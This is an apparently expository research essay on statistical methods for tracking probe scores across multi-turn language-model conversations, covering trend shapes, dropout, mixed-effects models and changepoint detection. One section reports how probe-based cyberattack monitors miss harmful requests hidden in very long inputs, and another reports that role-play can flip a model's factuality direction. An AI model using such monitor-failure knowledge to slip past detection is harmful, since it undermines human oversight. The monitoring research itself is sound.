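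Turn position can also stand in for the property that a researcher wants to detect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studies activation signals that a user's request still lacks information, in conversations of three to five turns where the user supplies the details gradually. Relative position, meaning the turn number divided by the conversation's total number of turns, was enough to predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.934. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

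The paper therefore also tests its claims within a single turn number. This fixes turn position but not relative position, since turn 3 is the last turn of some conversations and the middle of others. Relative position still reached 0.88 at turn 3. A monitor would not know in advance how long a conversation will last, so it could not calculate relative position. A model restricted to observable facts, such as turn position and context length, reached 0.68.

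### The shape of a trend

Researchers often fit a straight line to scores over turns, but at least three other shapes are plausible. These four series all start at 1 and are at or near 0 by turn 10 (own calculation):

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.00 | −1.11 |
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
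| Jump after turn 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Settling | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The logarithmic series is a + b·ln(t), where t is the turn number. This shape arises if each new turn changes the score in proportion to its share of the conversation so far, 1/t, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows roughly like a logarithm. We would expect a jump between the first and second turns if the score depends mainly on whether the context contains a previous reply.

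The settling series follows

s(t) = L + [s(1) − L]·φ^(t−1)

where L is the stable level and φ is the share of the remaining distance that is left after each turn. The AR(1) model produces exactly this shape, on average, when conversations start away from their long-run level. So an unusual opening followed by ordinary carry-over looks like drift at first. A straight line fitted to the ten turns of the settling series has a slope of −0.092 per turn and predicts −1.09 at turn 20, where the true value is 0.00. Fitted to turns 6 to 10 alone, the slope is −0.017 (own calculation). Comparing early and late slopes is a cheap check that any study with ten or more turns can run.

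Some recent results on behavior look more like an early jump or settling than steady drift. In *ContextEcho*, the change of persona was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. The sessions are long, so the persona may have jumped at the first turn or settled gradually before the first checkpoint. In *AMEL*, the bias from a one-sided history was about the same after 5 earlier judgments as after 50.

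Ko and Geiping (2026) argue in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that conversations between language models settle into regions specific to each model. They had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns, and turned each reply into a text embedding, so the trajectories describe what the models wrote, not the models' activations. Debates by different models began in much the same region and then moved apart. The pattern was the same when the models were not assigned sides, and selected debates reached similar endpoints when rerun with new random seeds. Someone who saw only the first few turns could easily mistake this movement for open-ended drift.

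The main statistic used to measure separation between these regions is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of each set. The ratio therefore can't fall below 1, and two identical sets would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2 (own calculation). On a separate clustering measure, endpoints group by model more than they would by chance, but only weakly, scoring 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1.

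The endpoint here is just the final reply, so it doesn't show whether the movement had stopped. A series that drifted steadily for 20 turns would also have an endpoint. The spread of replies across topics shrank for three models (to 60% of its initial value for Gemini Flash) and grew for the other five. The models' ratings of their own stance are better evidence of settling. When the researchers assigned no sides, these ratings leveled off, at values that differed between models.

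A direct test of whether scores settle at a stable level would use some openings that start them above the suspected level and others that start them below it. The two groups' scores would move closer together if they settle, but move in parallel if every conversation drifts by the same amount. The researcher has to assign the openings at random, because conversations picked for high scores at turn 1 will tend to fall at turn 2 anyway, since part of a high score is usually noise. On a second direction that Lu and colleagues tried, scores often fell in therapy and philosophy conversations, while in some writing conversations they began low and rose. This would fit scores settling at a level that depends on the domain.

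### Conversations that end early

The average can trend even if no conversation does. In the earlier example, it dropped to 0 in a single step when all the high-scoring conversations ended. Most researchers would probably notice a drop that abrupt and check how many conversations were left. Gradual departures are harder to spot. Suppose again that 50 conversations always score 1 and 50 always score 0. If 20% of the high-scoring conversations and 5% of the low-scoring ones end after each turn, the result is a smooth decline (own calculation):

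| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring conversations left | 50 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 7 |
| Low-scoring conversations left | 50 | 48 | 45 | 41 | 32 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

One remedy is to average the changes from each turn to the next, using only conversations that reached both turns. In this example every change is zero, which is the right answer. Another remedy is to follow only the conversations that lasted all ten turns, though the result applies only to long conversations. Neither remedy works if the change itself ends the conversation. For example, if users sense trouble and leave before the gloomy reply appears, the scores don't include the fall.

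*DelusionEval* has the same problem because it requires exactly N prior messages, and only windows far into long conversations have 350 messages before them. The windows at N = 350 may come from different people and more intense conversations than those at N = 0. Moore and colleagues therefore plot two of their results for a constant set of windows as well. Even then, the plots show only an average, which can be flat while some conversations rise and others fall. Random slopes describe this variation between conversations.

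### Does the score keep its meaning?

All of this assumes that a score of 1 means the same thing at turn 10 as at turn 1. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this assumption for directions that separate true answers from false ones.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. At each turn of a conversation, they added a yes/no question to the text so far, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. With φ(q,a) as the score of answer a to question q, they calculated a margin:

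margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

The margin is positive when true answers score as more factual than false ones. The researchers first fitted a direction on questions with no preceding conversation. A short script announcing "opposite day", with two examples of wrong answers, was enough to turn the margin negative. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the direction had to separate true from false in both settings.

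The researchers next replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the conversation's own topic, it became negative, meaning that false answers now scored as more factual than true ones along the direction. The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the script as they could, and got a similar result.

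Turn position and context length can't explain the flip on their own, because the generic questions and the topical ones came after the same text. Another script, in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, supports this, because the margin swings back and forth with the speaker while position and length only increase. Scoring both speakers in one series would give a strongly negative lag-1 autocorrelation, and scoring one speaker alone would hide the swings.

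The model's share of the context isn't a sufficient explanation either. In another test, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's scripted reply supplied it, so nearly all of the context was the model's text, yet the margins changed much less than in the conversations. Since the story took only one turn, the number of exchanges may still matter.

The direction may never have represented factuality. It may instead have tracked, throughout the conversation, the answer that suits the character the model is playing. Gemma's answers changed along with the scores. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% with no conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%. Lampinen and colleagues themselves favor role-play over changed beliefs as the explanation. Under both explanations, the label "factual" is wrong by the end of the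 conversation, so the difference matters little in practice to someone who has given the axis that label.

The effect may depend on the model. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little change. When the researchers added one more exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticizes its earlier answers, the margin recovered substantially but didn't become positive again. They tested only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

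Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs, can also have opposite effects depending on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction at the token just before the answer. Steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions after the chakra conversation. The effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation.

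A direction found on single messages may also differ from the one that works best in conversations. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the angle between the two was 81.2 degrees for the Granite model, close to the roughly 90 degrees expected for unrelated directions. Leaving the model's own replies out of the context reduced the angle only to 78.6 degrees, so the replies account for little of the difference.

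Researchers measuring happiness could check whether the scale of their scores changes by adding a clearly happy reply and a clearly sad one to a copy of the conversation at every turn, and measuring the gap between the two scores. If the gap shrinks from 2.0 at turn 1 to 0.5 at turn 10, a difference of 0.4 between two conversations is a fifth of the gap at turn 1 and four fifths at turn 10 (own calculation). The reference replies should be about the conversation's topic. Generic replies could pass the check even when the scores that matter have changed sign, as happened with the generic science questions.

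### Long inputs and diluted averages

A score can also fail in long contexts while the direction still works. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested the probes on long inputs that hid a harmful request among large amounts of code, and on harmless long inputs averaging over 900,000 tokens.

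| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention-weighted, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, long training inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

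The plain average fails because the request is a very small part of the input. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token input score 6 points higher than the rest, they raise the average by 0.0007. The maximum gives more false alarms on longer inputs, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 (own calculation).

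The probe with ten-token windows missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, even though it had no long inputs in its training data, which shows that the relevant information was still in the activations. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit into the accelerators' memory.

Chat transcripts are much shorter than this, but the same two effects can create trends in them. If a researcher averages over the whole context and the turns are equally long, a change of 1 in the tenth reply's mean activation moves the score by only about 0.1. If the score is the maximum over the context so far, it can never fall. Scoring each reply separately avoids both problems, provided the replies stay about equally long.

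### When to remove a trend

Whether to remove a trend depends on the question. If the question is whether the model's happiness score tracks its own mood ratings, it often makes sense to subtract the average at each turn from both series, because a shared decline would otherwise be enough to produce a correlation. The same subtraction can't be used to test whether happiness declines over a conversation, because it sets the average at every turn to zero and so removes the decline, whatever caused it. Subtracting the average of neutral conversations instead preserves any decline beyond the one found in those conversations.

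Fitting a straight line to each conversation and keeping only the residuals is even riskier in short series. Suppose a score is 0 for five turns and 1 for the next five. A straight line accounts for 76% of the variance, although the score never changes gradually. The residuals jump by 0.85 between turns 5 and 6, but they also decline steadily before and after the jump (own calculation). A researcher who saw only the residuals might try to explain these declines, which come from subtracting the line.

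Controlling for context length can also remove a real effect. If long conversations make a model gloomier because gloomy text accumulates in the context, holding that text fixed leaves only the influence turn position has by other routes, which may be none. Similarly, the length coefficient in the *DelusionEval* regression excludes any effect that works through the greater frequency of earlier delusional replies. That is useful for studying the mechanism, but someone who wants to know how much riskier a chat becomes after another 100 messages needs the total effect, estimated without that control.

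## Differences between conversations as random effects

The average trend can be flat even when scores rise in some conversations and fall in others. A mixed-effects model estimates both the average trend and how much conversations vary around it in one regression. This variation matters even to a researcher who only cares about the average trend, because it affects how precisely the trend can be estimated from a limited number of conversations.

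### The regression, term by term

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, build such a regression one term at a time for an experiment on reaction times, and the same steps work for activation scores. Let x(t) = t − 5.5 be the turn position counted from the middle of a ten-turn conversation. The simplest regression is

s(c,t) = β₀ + β₁·x(t) + e(c,t)

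where β₀ is the average level, β₁ is the average change per turn, and the remainder e(c,t) is whatever the line misses. This version treats every score as independent.

The next step adds a random intercept u₀(c), the lasting offset of conversation c. The model treats the 100 offsets as draws from a normal distribution around zero, rather than as unrelated constants, and the software estimates the standard deviation of that distribution. The offsets are called "random" because a new batch of conversations would bring new ones. β₀ and β₁ would stay the same, so they are called fixed effects.

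A random intercept moves a conversation's whole line up or down but leaves its slope alone. The random slope u₁(c) lets the slope vary too:

s(c,t) = [β₀ + u₀(c)] + [β₁ + u₁(c)]·x(t) + e(c,t)

Suppose the average level is 0.2 and the average trend is −0.05 per turn. A conversation with an offset of 0.6 and a slope deviation of 0.07 has a level of 0.8 and rises by 0.02 per turn, even though scores decline on average. Its line reaches 0.89 at turn 10. If the actual score at that turn is 0.70, the remainder is −0.19.

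### False trends without random slopes

Suppose 20 conversations of ten turns have no average trend, but their slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 per turn, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope fitted to one conversation has a standard error of 0.5/√82.5 = 0.055, where 82.5 is the sum of x(t)² over the ten turns. The fitted slopes therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.055²) = 0.114, and their average over the 20 conversations has a standard error of 0.114/√20 = 0.0255.

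A regression with random intercepts only has no term for the varying slopes, so they end up in the remainder and raise its standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.58. The regression then treats this larger remainder as independent from turn to turn and gives the trend a standard error of 0.0143. A researcher who uses it will report a trend whenever chance moves the average slope by 1.1 actual standard errors, which happens 27% of the time instead of 5%. The rate depends strongly on the length of the conversations (own calculation):

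| Turns in each of 20 conversations | False trends, random intercepts only |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 57% |

Collecting more conversations doesn't lower the rate. It is still 27% with 100 conversations of ten turns, because the reported and actual standard errors shrink by the same factor.

*Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models* (Murphy, Weaver and Hendricks, 2022) reports the same problem in simulated growth curves of mice. When the mice differed in growth rate and the regression had no random slopes, tests for a difference in growth between two treatment groups gave far too many false positives at every sample size. The problem also affects tests of interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. In the simulations in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, the false-positive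 rate with only random intercepts was 6.9% with four repetitions per condition, 12.4% with eight and 19.7% with 16. With all the random slopes that the design allowed, it stayed between 4.6% and 6.2%.

### Simpler alternatives

The two-step method fits an ordinary line to each conversation, keeps only the slopes, and tests whether their average differs from zero with a one-sample t-test. In the example, it reduces 200 scores to 20 slopes and has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. When all conversations have the same length, its result for the average trend is essentially the same as that of the regression with random slopes.

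The two methods differ when conversations have different lengths. In the example, a slope fitted to five turns has a variance of 0.035, and one fitted to ten turns has a variance of 0.013. The regression therefore gives the longer conversation 2.7 times the weight of the shorter one (own calculation), while the t-test weights both equally. The regression is more precise, but if long conversations drift differently from short ones, its average mostly describes the long ones.

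Economists often give every conversation its own constant, an approach they call fixed effects. This removes all lasting differences in level between conversations, with no assumption about their distribution. But the regression then can't estimate the effect of anything that stays constant throughout a conversation, such as the system prompt. Fixed effects also don't account for slopes that vary between conversations, so in the example this approach too produces a false trend 27% of the time.

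Cluster-robust standard errors leave the ordinary regression as it is and recalculate only the uncertainty. For each conversation, the researcher multiplies the residuals ê(c,t) by x(t) and adds them up over its turns. With N conversations of equal length, the variance of the trend is

Var(β₁) ≈ Σ_c [Σ_t x(t)·ê(c,t)]² / [N·Σ_t x(t)²]²

The formula sums the residuals within each conversation before squaring, so it allows for any pattern of dependence within a conversation, including slopes that vary between conversations. But it needs many conversations. With the usual threshold of 1.96 and no small-sample correction, the false-positive rate is 7% with 20 conversations and 15% with five (own calculation). The conversation-level bootstrap also needs many conversations.

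### Shrinkage

The regression with random slopes also estimates the slope of each individual conversation. Suppose the average trend is zero and one conversation's fitted line rises by 0.20 per turn. Some of that rise is probably noise, so the regression keeps only the share

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/Σx²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the slopes and σ that of the remainder. With ten turns, λ is 0.77 and the estimate shrinks to 0.15. With five turns, λ is 0.29 and the same fitted slope shrinks to about 0.06 (own calculation). This is shrinkage, or partial pooling. It is useful for choosing which conversations to read closely, because the steepest fitted lines tend to come from the shortest conversations.

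Shrunken slopes shouldn't go into the second step of a two-step test. They vary less than the fitted slopes but have the same average, so in the example with 20 conversations a t-test on them gives a false positive about one time in eight (own calculation).

*Analyzing nested experimental designs* objects that partial pooling makes unbiased estimation impossible. This is true for individual conversations, because the regression deliberately pulls their estimates toward the average. The estimate of the average trend is still unbiased, provided that the offsets and slopes are unrelated to the variables in the regression.

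### How many random effects?

Barr and colleagues recommend that any test planned in advance use the maximal structure, which includes every random intercept and slope the design allows. They found that regressions with only random intercepts could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates, and that unnecessary random slopes reduced power, the chance of detecting a real effect, surprisingly little.

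Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, dispute the claim about power. They simulated an experiment in which 50 people respond to the same 20 items under two conditions, with no variation in the slopes. The maximal regression detected a real effect 36.4% of the time, while a regression with only random intercepts detected it 45.5% of the time. The maximal regression's false-positive rate was 3.0%, which is stricter than necessary. They recommend starting from the maximal structure and removing terms as long as the fit doesn't become clearly worse. When they let the slopes vary by a small amount, this procedure had more power than the maximal regression and a similar false-positive rate.

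Studies still differ in which random effects they include. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants by many laboratories, began with a near-maximal random-effects structure and simplified it after the software failed to find a stable solution. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* left out all random slopes because 24 items per translation direction were too few to estimate them.

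The case for random slopes seems much stronger for a trend over turns than the general dispute suggests, because only one slope is in question. If the slopes of 20 conversations don't vary and a regression with only random intercepts has 80% power, the two-step test, which allows for varying slopes, has 76% (own calculation). This loss of four percentage points is small compared with the 27% false-positive rate that the regression can have when slopes do vary.

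The decision is harder with few conversations. With five ten-turn conversations whose slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the software will estimate the slope variation as exactly zero about 30% of the time (own calculation), a result called a singular fit. The regression then behaves as if it had no random slopes, and many researchers would drop the term because of the zero. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study with two to eight mountain ranges as groups, found that singular fits were associated with too many false positives when there were few groups. The two-step test avoids this problem because it doesn't need an estimate of the slope variation, though with five slopes it will detect only large trends.

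### Autocorrelation left in the remainder

Random intercepts and slopes describe differences that last for a whole conversation. Carry-over from one turn to the next stays in the residuals, which the standard regression assumes are independent.

Suppose all conversations have the same slope, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5 and carry-over of 0.5. Over ten turns, a run of high scores near the end looks like a rising line. With random intercepts only, the researcher finds a false trend 20% of the time. With random slopes, the test of the average trend is sound, because the regression treats the accidental slopes as real variation between conversations. But it estimates a standard deviation of about 0.06 for slopes that are identical (own calculation). To claim that conversations drift in different directions, the researcher therefore needs a regression that also models the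 carry-over.

Murphy and colleagues do this by giving the remainder a first-order autoregressive structure. In their reanalysis of an experiment on mouse growth, the best of eight regressions combined this structure with a random slope for each mouse.

In *The Cave of Shadows* (2015), Baayen, Vasishth and colleagues use generalized additive mixed models, which can replace each participant's straight line with a smooth curve that can follow a participant who tires, recovers and tires again. *Autocorrelated errors in experimental data in the language sciences* (2016) proposes the same kind of model. A critique listed in *A note on the modeling of the effects of experimental time* (2021) is titled "More risks but hardly any benefit". Baayen and colleagues also advise against fitting the most complex model possible. With ten turns per conversation, a separate curve for each conversation would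 probably fit a good deal of noise, and it could also absorb the drift under study.

### Associations within and between conversations

Random effects can also mislead when the question is how two measures go together. Take three short conversations with a happiness score and the model's own rating of its happiness (invented numbers):

| Conversation | Scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
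| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 6, 5 |

Within each conversation, the rating falls by one point for each point the score rises. Between conversations, the average rating rises by one point for each extra point of average score. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of +0.6, even though the correlation within every conversation is −1.

A regression with random intercepts doesn't automatically separate the two. Its slope is a weighted average of the within-conversation and between-conversation slopes, with weights that depend on the variances. If the offsets and the remainder each had a variance of 1, the weights here would be equal and the estimated slope would be zero (own calculation). To separate them, the researcher splits the score into the conversation's average s̄(c) and the deviation from it:

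rating(c,t) = β₀ + β_W·[s(c,t) − s̄(c)] + β_B·s̄(c) + u₀(c) + e(c,t)

β_W shows whether the rating follows the score from turn to turn, and β_B whether happier conversations get higher ratings. A positive β_B could simply come from topics, since a talk about a holiday may raise both measures. β_W is the better evidence that the model reports on a changing state, but only after removing any trend that both series share.

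### Scores and ratings in *Don't Ask*

Martorell and Bianchi use most of these methods. They had eight open models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each hold a ten-turn conversation with a simulated user on each of the same 100 topics. They built four contrast directions, which they call probes, for wellbeing (happy against sad), interest, focus and impulsivity. They averaged the activations over each reply to get a score. At every turn they also asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9, and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

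For each of the four concepts they fitted one regression to all eight models. With m for the language model and k for the topic, it can be written as

rating(m,k,t) = α_m + β_m·s(m,k,t) + γ_m·ln t + w(k) + u₀(m,k) + u₁(m,k)·ln t + e(m,k,t)

The α, β and γ terms give each language model its own level, association and trend. w(k) is a topic offset shared by all eight conversations about that topic, while u₀ and u₁ are the random intercept and slope for a single conversation. The trend follows the logarithm of the turn number, which fitted better than a straight line for all four concepts. To estimate drift, the researchers dropped the score from the right-hand side and analysed ratings and scores separately.

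Averaged over the eight models, the changes were (the fourth column is an own calculation):

| | Rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | Score, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | Score, turn 2 to 10, expected from the log curve | Score, turn 2 to 10, fitted without turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
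| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | +0.45 | +0.14 |

On average across the models, ratings and scores moved in opposite directions for three of the concepts. The models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused as conversations went on, while their scores moved toward sad, bored and distracted. Qwen 7B's interest and focus scores instead rose by about half a standard deviation.

In the last column, which excludes turn 1, the change in focus is no longer distinguishable from zero. Only interest keeps falling about as fast as the logarithmic curve predicts. For the other three concepts, most of the change happens between the first and second replies, so their "drift" looks more like a difference between opening a conversation and continuing one than a gradual change of mood.

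With the trends removed, the association between score and rating was weak before the rating question and stronger after it. The figures give the change in rating, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of score:

| | Reply before the question | Just after the question | Start of the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
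| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Averaged over all 32 combinations of model and concept, the score explained 1.0% of the within-conversation variance in ratings before the question and 8.4% after it. The association varied widely between combinations. For interest after the question, it was 0.88 in LLaMA 8B and −0.09 in Gemma 4B.

The score after the question comes from a single token, while the earlier one is an average over a reply, so the difference might only reflect how the activations were read. Martorell and Bianchi checked this with the single token at which the reply begins. The score at that token was also weakly associated with the rating, at 0.14 for wellbeing and 0.04 or less for the rest. They also asked a question about text length. It shifted the wellbeing score about as far as the question about feelings did, but the shifted score had an association of only 0.07 with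 the wellbeing rating. The rating therefore seems tied to the state that its own question produces.

An experiment on LLaMA 3B supports the same conclusion. Adding a direction to the activations during the last reply moved the score by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation but barely changed the rating that followed. Adding it from the question onward had 68% to 104% of the effect of adding it throughout.

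Leaving out the turn term changes these results substantially. Of the 32 associations before the question, 11 became significantly negative and 7 were significantly positive. For wellbeing in LLaMA 8B and Gemma 4B, a significant positive association became a significant negative one. In both models, the scores fell and the ratings rose over the conversation, and these opposite trends outweighed the small tendency of scores and ratings to move together from turn to turn.

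The researchers also compared conversations by correlating scores with ratings separately at each turn. For the reply before the question, the average correlation was about 0.1 at every turn. For the token at which the reply begins, it was 0.22 at turn 1, but most of that came from 40 topics written to draw out a particular state. The correlation was 0.27 for those topics and 0.13 for everyday ones. The opening message probably influenced the score and the rating separately, which can produce a correlation without any self-knowledge.

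The regression has no random slope for the association between scores and ratings. If ratings follow scores closely in some conversations and not in others, the intervals around the associations are too narrow, for the same reason as in the example with 20 trends. This matters most for the small associations before the question, but it is no reason to think they are larger than estimated.

### What changed from the earlier version

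Martorell and Bianchi reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a version of the paper from earlier in 2026. That version was based mainly on 40 conversations with LLaMA 3B, and the correlations between the score before the question and the rating were 0.40 to 0.76. For wellbeing and interest in LLaMA 8B, they reached 0.93 and 0.96. Martorell and Bianchi took this as evidence of introspection that can improve with model size. In the current version, the associations before the question are 0.01 to 0.06 for LLaMA 3B, none of them significant, and there is no improvement from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They now caution against using numeric self-reports to measure these states.

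The earlier regressions had a random intercept for each conversation but no random slopes, and the regression for the association had no turn term. The earlier claim that the association changes over a conversation came from an interaction test with only random intercepts, which produces more false positives as repetitions accumulate. When a regression was singular, the researchers used the two-step method instead, calculating one slope per conversation and testing those slopes. They described this as losing some information, but since every conversation had ten turns, it lost almost nothing about the average trend. It also handled varying slopes correctly, so it was safer than the main analysis.

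But better regressions can't explain the whole reversal. The earlier version also reported correlations across the 40 conversations at turn 1 alone, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. A correlation at a single turn contains no drift and doesn't depend on random slopes. The comparable average over all eight models is now 0.13. Drift has also changed direction in LLaMA 3B, where interest and focus used to rise over a conversation and now fall by 0.39 and 0.35 standard deviations. Between the two versions, the researchers increased the number of conversations and changed the layers where they read several concepts. These changes in measurement probably mattered at least as much as the statistics, which is a reason to be careful with the sign of any drift measured along a single direction.

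### Shared topics and simulated users

The 800 conversations in the current version pair each of 100 topics with each of eight models, so statisticians call topic and model crossed. If a sad topic lowers the wellbeing score in all eight models, its eight conversations partly repeat the same information. If topic accounts for half of the variance between conversation averages, the overall average is only as precise as one from about 178 independent conversations (own calculation).

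Shared topics help when comparing two models, because the topic affects both models' scores alike and cancels in the difference. In the same example, sharing topics halves the variance of that difference compared with using separate topics for each model.

Martorell and Bianchi give each topic an offset, and their bootstrap resamples whole topics, keeping all eight conversations on a topic together. But their regression for drift has no random slope for the topic. If topics account for 20% of the variance between the fitted slopes, the standard error of the average drift should be 1.55 times as large as the one from the regression, and a test at the 5% level would have a false-positive rate of 21%. Even with the larger standard error, the smallest of the four average drifts in the scores, −0.33 for focus, would be about six standard errors from zero (own calculation). Omitting the random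 slope therefore doesn't undermine the main finding on drift, but it could matter in a study with fewer topics or smaller effects.

Personas and simulated users need the same treatment. For the conversations that Lu and colleagues collected, a regression could include an offset and a slope for the persona as well as for the topic, but with only five personas per domain it would estimate their variation very poorly. If the same language model plays the user in every conversation, the regression can't estimate that user's influence. For example, if the simulated user becomes more cheerful after the first few turns in every conversation, the regression will include that trend in the average drift. Separating the trend from the rest of the drift would require new conversations with other simulated users or with people.

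## Gradual drift or sudden change: locating changepoints

A random slope describes each conversation's drift as a straight line, but scores can also hold steady for several turns and then drop. In the example table, conversation 3 begins slightly happy and ends clearly sad. A straight line through its ten scores would obscure the turn at which they fell, and that turn is the best clue to the cause.

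### Jumps, trends, outliers and wandering

A changepoint is a turn at which the level, slope or variance of a series changes abruptly and the change lasts. A single odd score is an outlier, so a drop at the last turn could be either. A trend spreads the change over many turns. A random walk can also end far from where it began, but no single turn accounts for the change. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) trained its human annotators on artificial series with known answers, including a random walk for which the correct answer was no changepoint.

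Jumps and trends are hard to tell apart in short series. If ten scores fall steadily, a single jump fitted in the middle accounts for 76% of their variance, and a straight line accounts for the same share when the scores actually jump there. If a score drops by 1 halfway through a ten-turn conversation, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, a straight line fits better than the true jump 21% of the time. Adding up the fits over ten such conversations lowers this to about 1% (own calculation).

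These figures assume that the researcher knows where the jump would be. In practice, the researcher tries every position and keeps the one that fits best, which gives jumps an advantage over straight lines. A fair comparison has to correct for this search.

### A search with a penalty

Let the ten scores of conversation 3 be 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, −0.2, 0.3, −0.6, −1.4, −0.5 and −1.3, again with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A common approach, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, set out, is to choose the changepoints that minimise

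Σ C(segment) + β·m

where m is the number of changepoints and C is a cost that measures how badly one level fits a segment. Here C is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, divided by the noise variance of 0.25. Without the penalty β, the best solution would make every turn its own segment, at a cost of zero. One standard penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), sets β = p·ln n, where p is the number of parameters that each changepoint adds. A new level and a position make two, so β is 2 × ln 10 = 4.6. The costs before the penalty are (own calculation):

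| Change after turn | None | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21.2 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 16.0 |

The best single change comes after turn 6. Its cost, including the penalty, is 10.0, compared with 21.2 for no change. Adding a second change after turn 4 would reduce the cost before penalties by only another 1.0, which is less than the penalty for adding it.

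Ten turns allow just 512 segmentations, so a computer can try them all. For long series, Killick and colleagues developed a faster method called PELT (pruned exact linear time), which finds the same best solution. It works forward through the series. Let F(s) be the lowest penalised cost for the first s turns, and let t be the last changepoint before s. Then

F(s) = min over t of [F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) + β], with F(0) = −β

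The best solution for the first t turns is already known, so each step only has to decide where the latest segment begins. For conversation 3, the penalised costs develop like this (own calculation):

| Turns read so far | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Best solution with a change | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

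After seven turns, PELT still prefers no change, because the −0.6 could be noise. After eight, it places a change after turn 6.

The pruning saves time by discarding values of t that cannot improve the result. If F(t) + C(t+1, …, s) is at least F(s), a solution with its last changepoint at s will always do at least as well as one with its last changepoint at t. At turn 8, this rules out "no change" and changes after turns 1, 2 and 3, so PELT never considers them again.

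### Probabilities for each position

The search returns one answer and doesn't show whether other answers fit nearly as well. A Bayesian changepoint model gives each possibility a probability. A simple version allows at most one change. Its prior gives "no change" and "one change" equal probability and, if there is a change, treats all nine positions as equally likely. The prior for each segment's level is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

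For each position, the model calculates how probable the ten scores are, averaged over all the levels that the two segments might have. The average of these nine values, divided by the value for no change, is the Bayes factor. For conversation 3 it is 92, so the probability of a change rises from 50% to 99%. Given that there was a change, the probabilities of its position are (own calculation):

| Change after turn | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Any other |
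|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9% | 6% | 64% | 20% | 2% |

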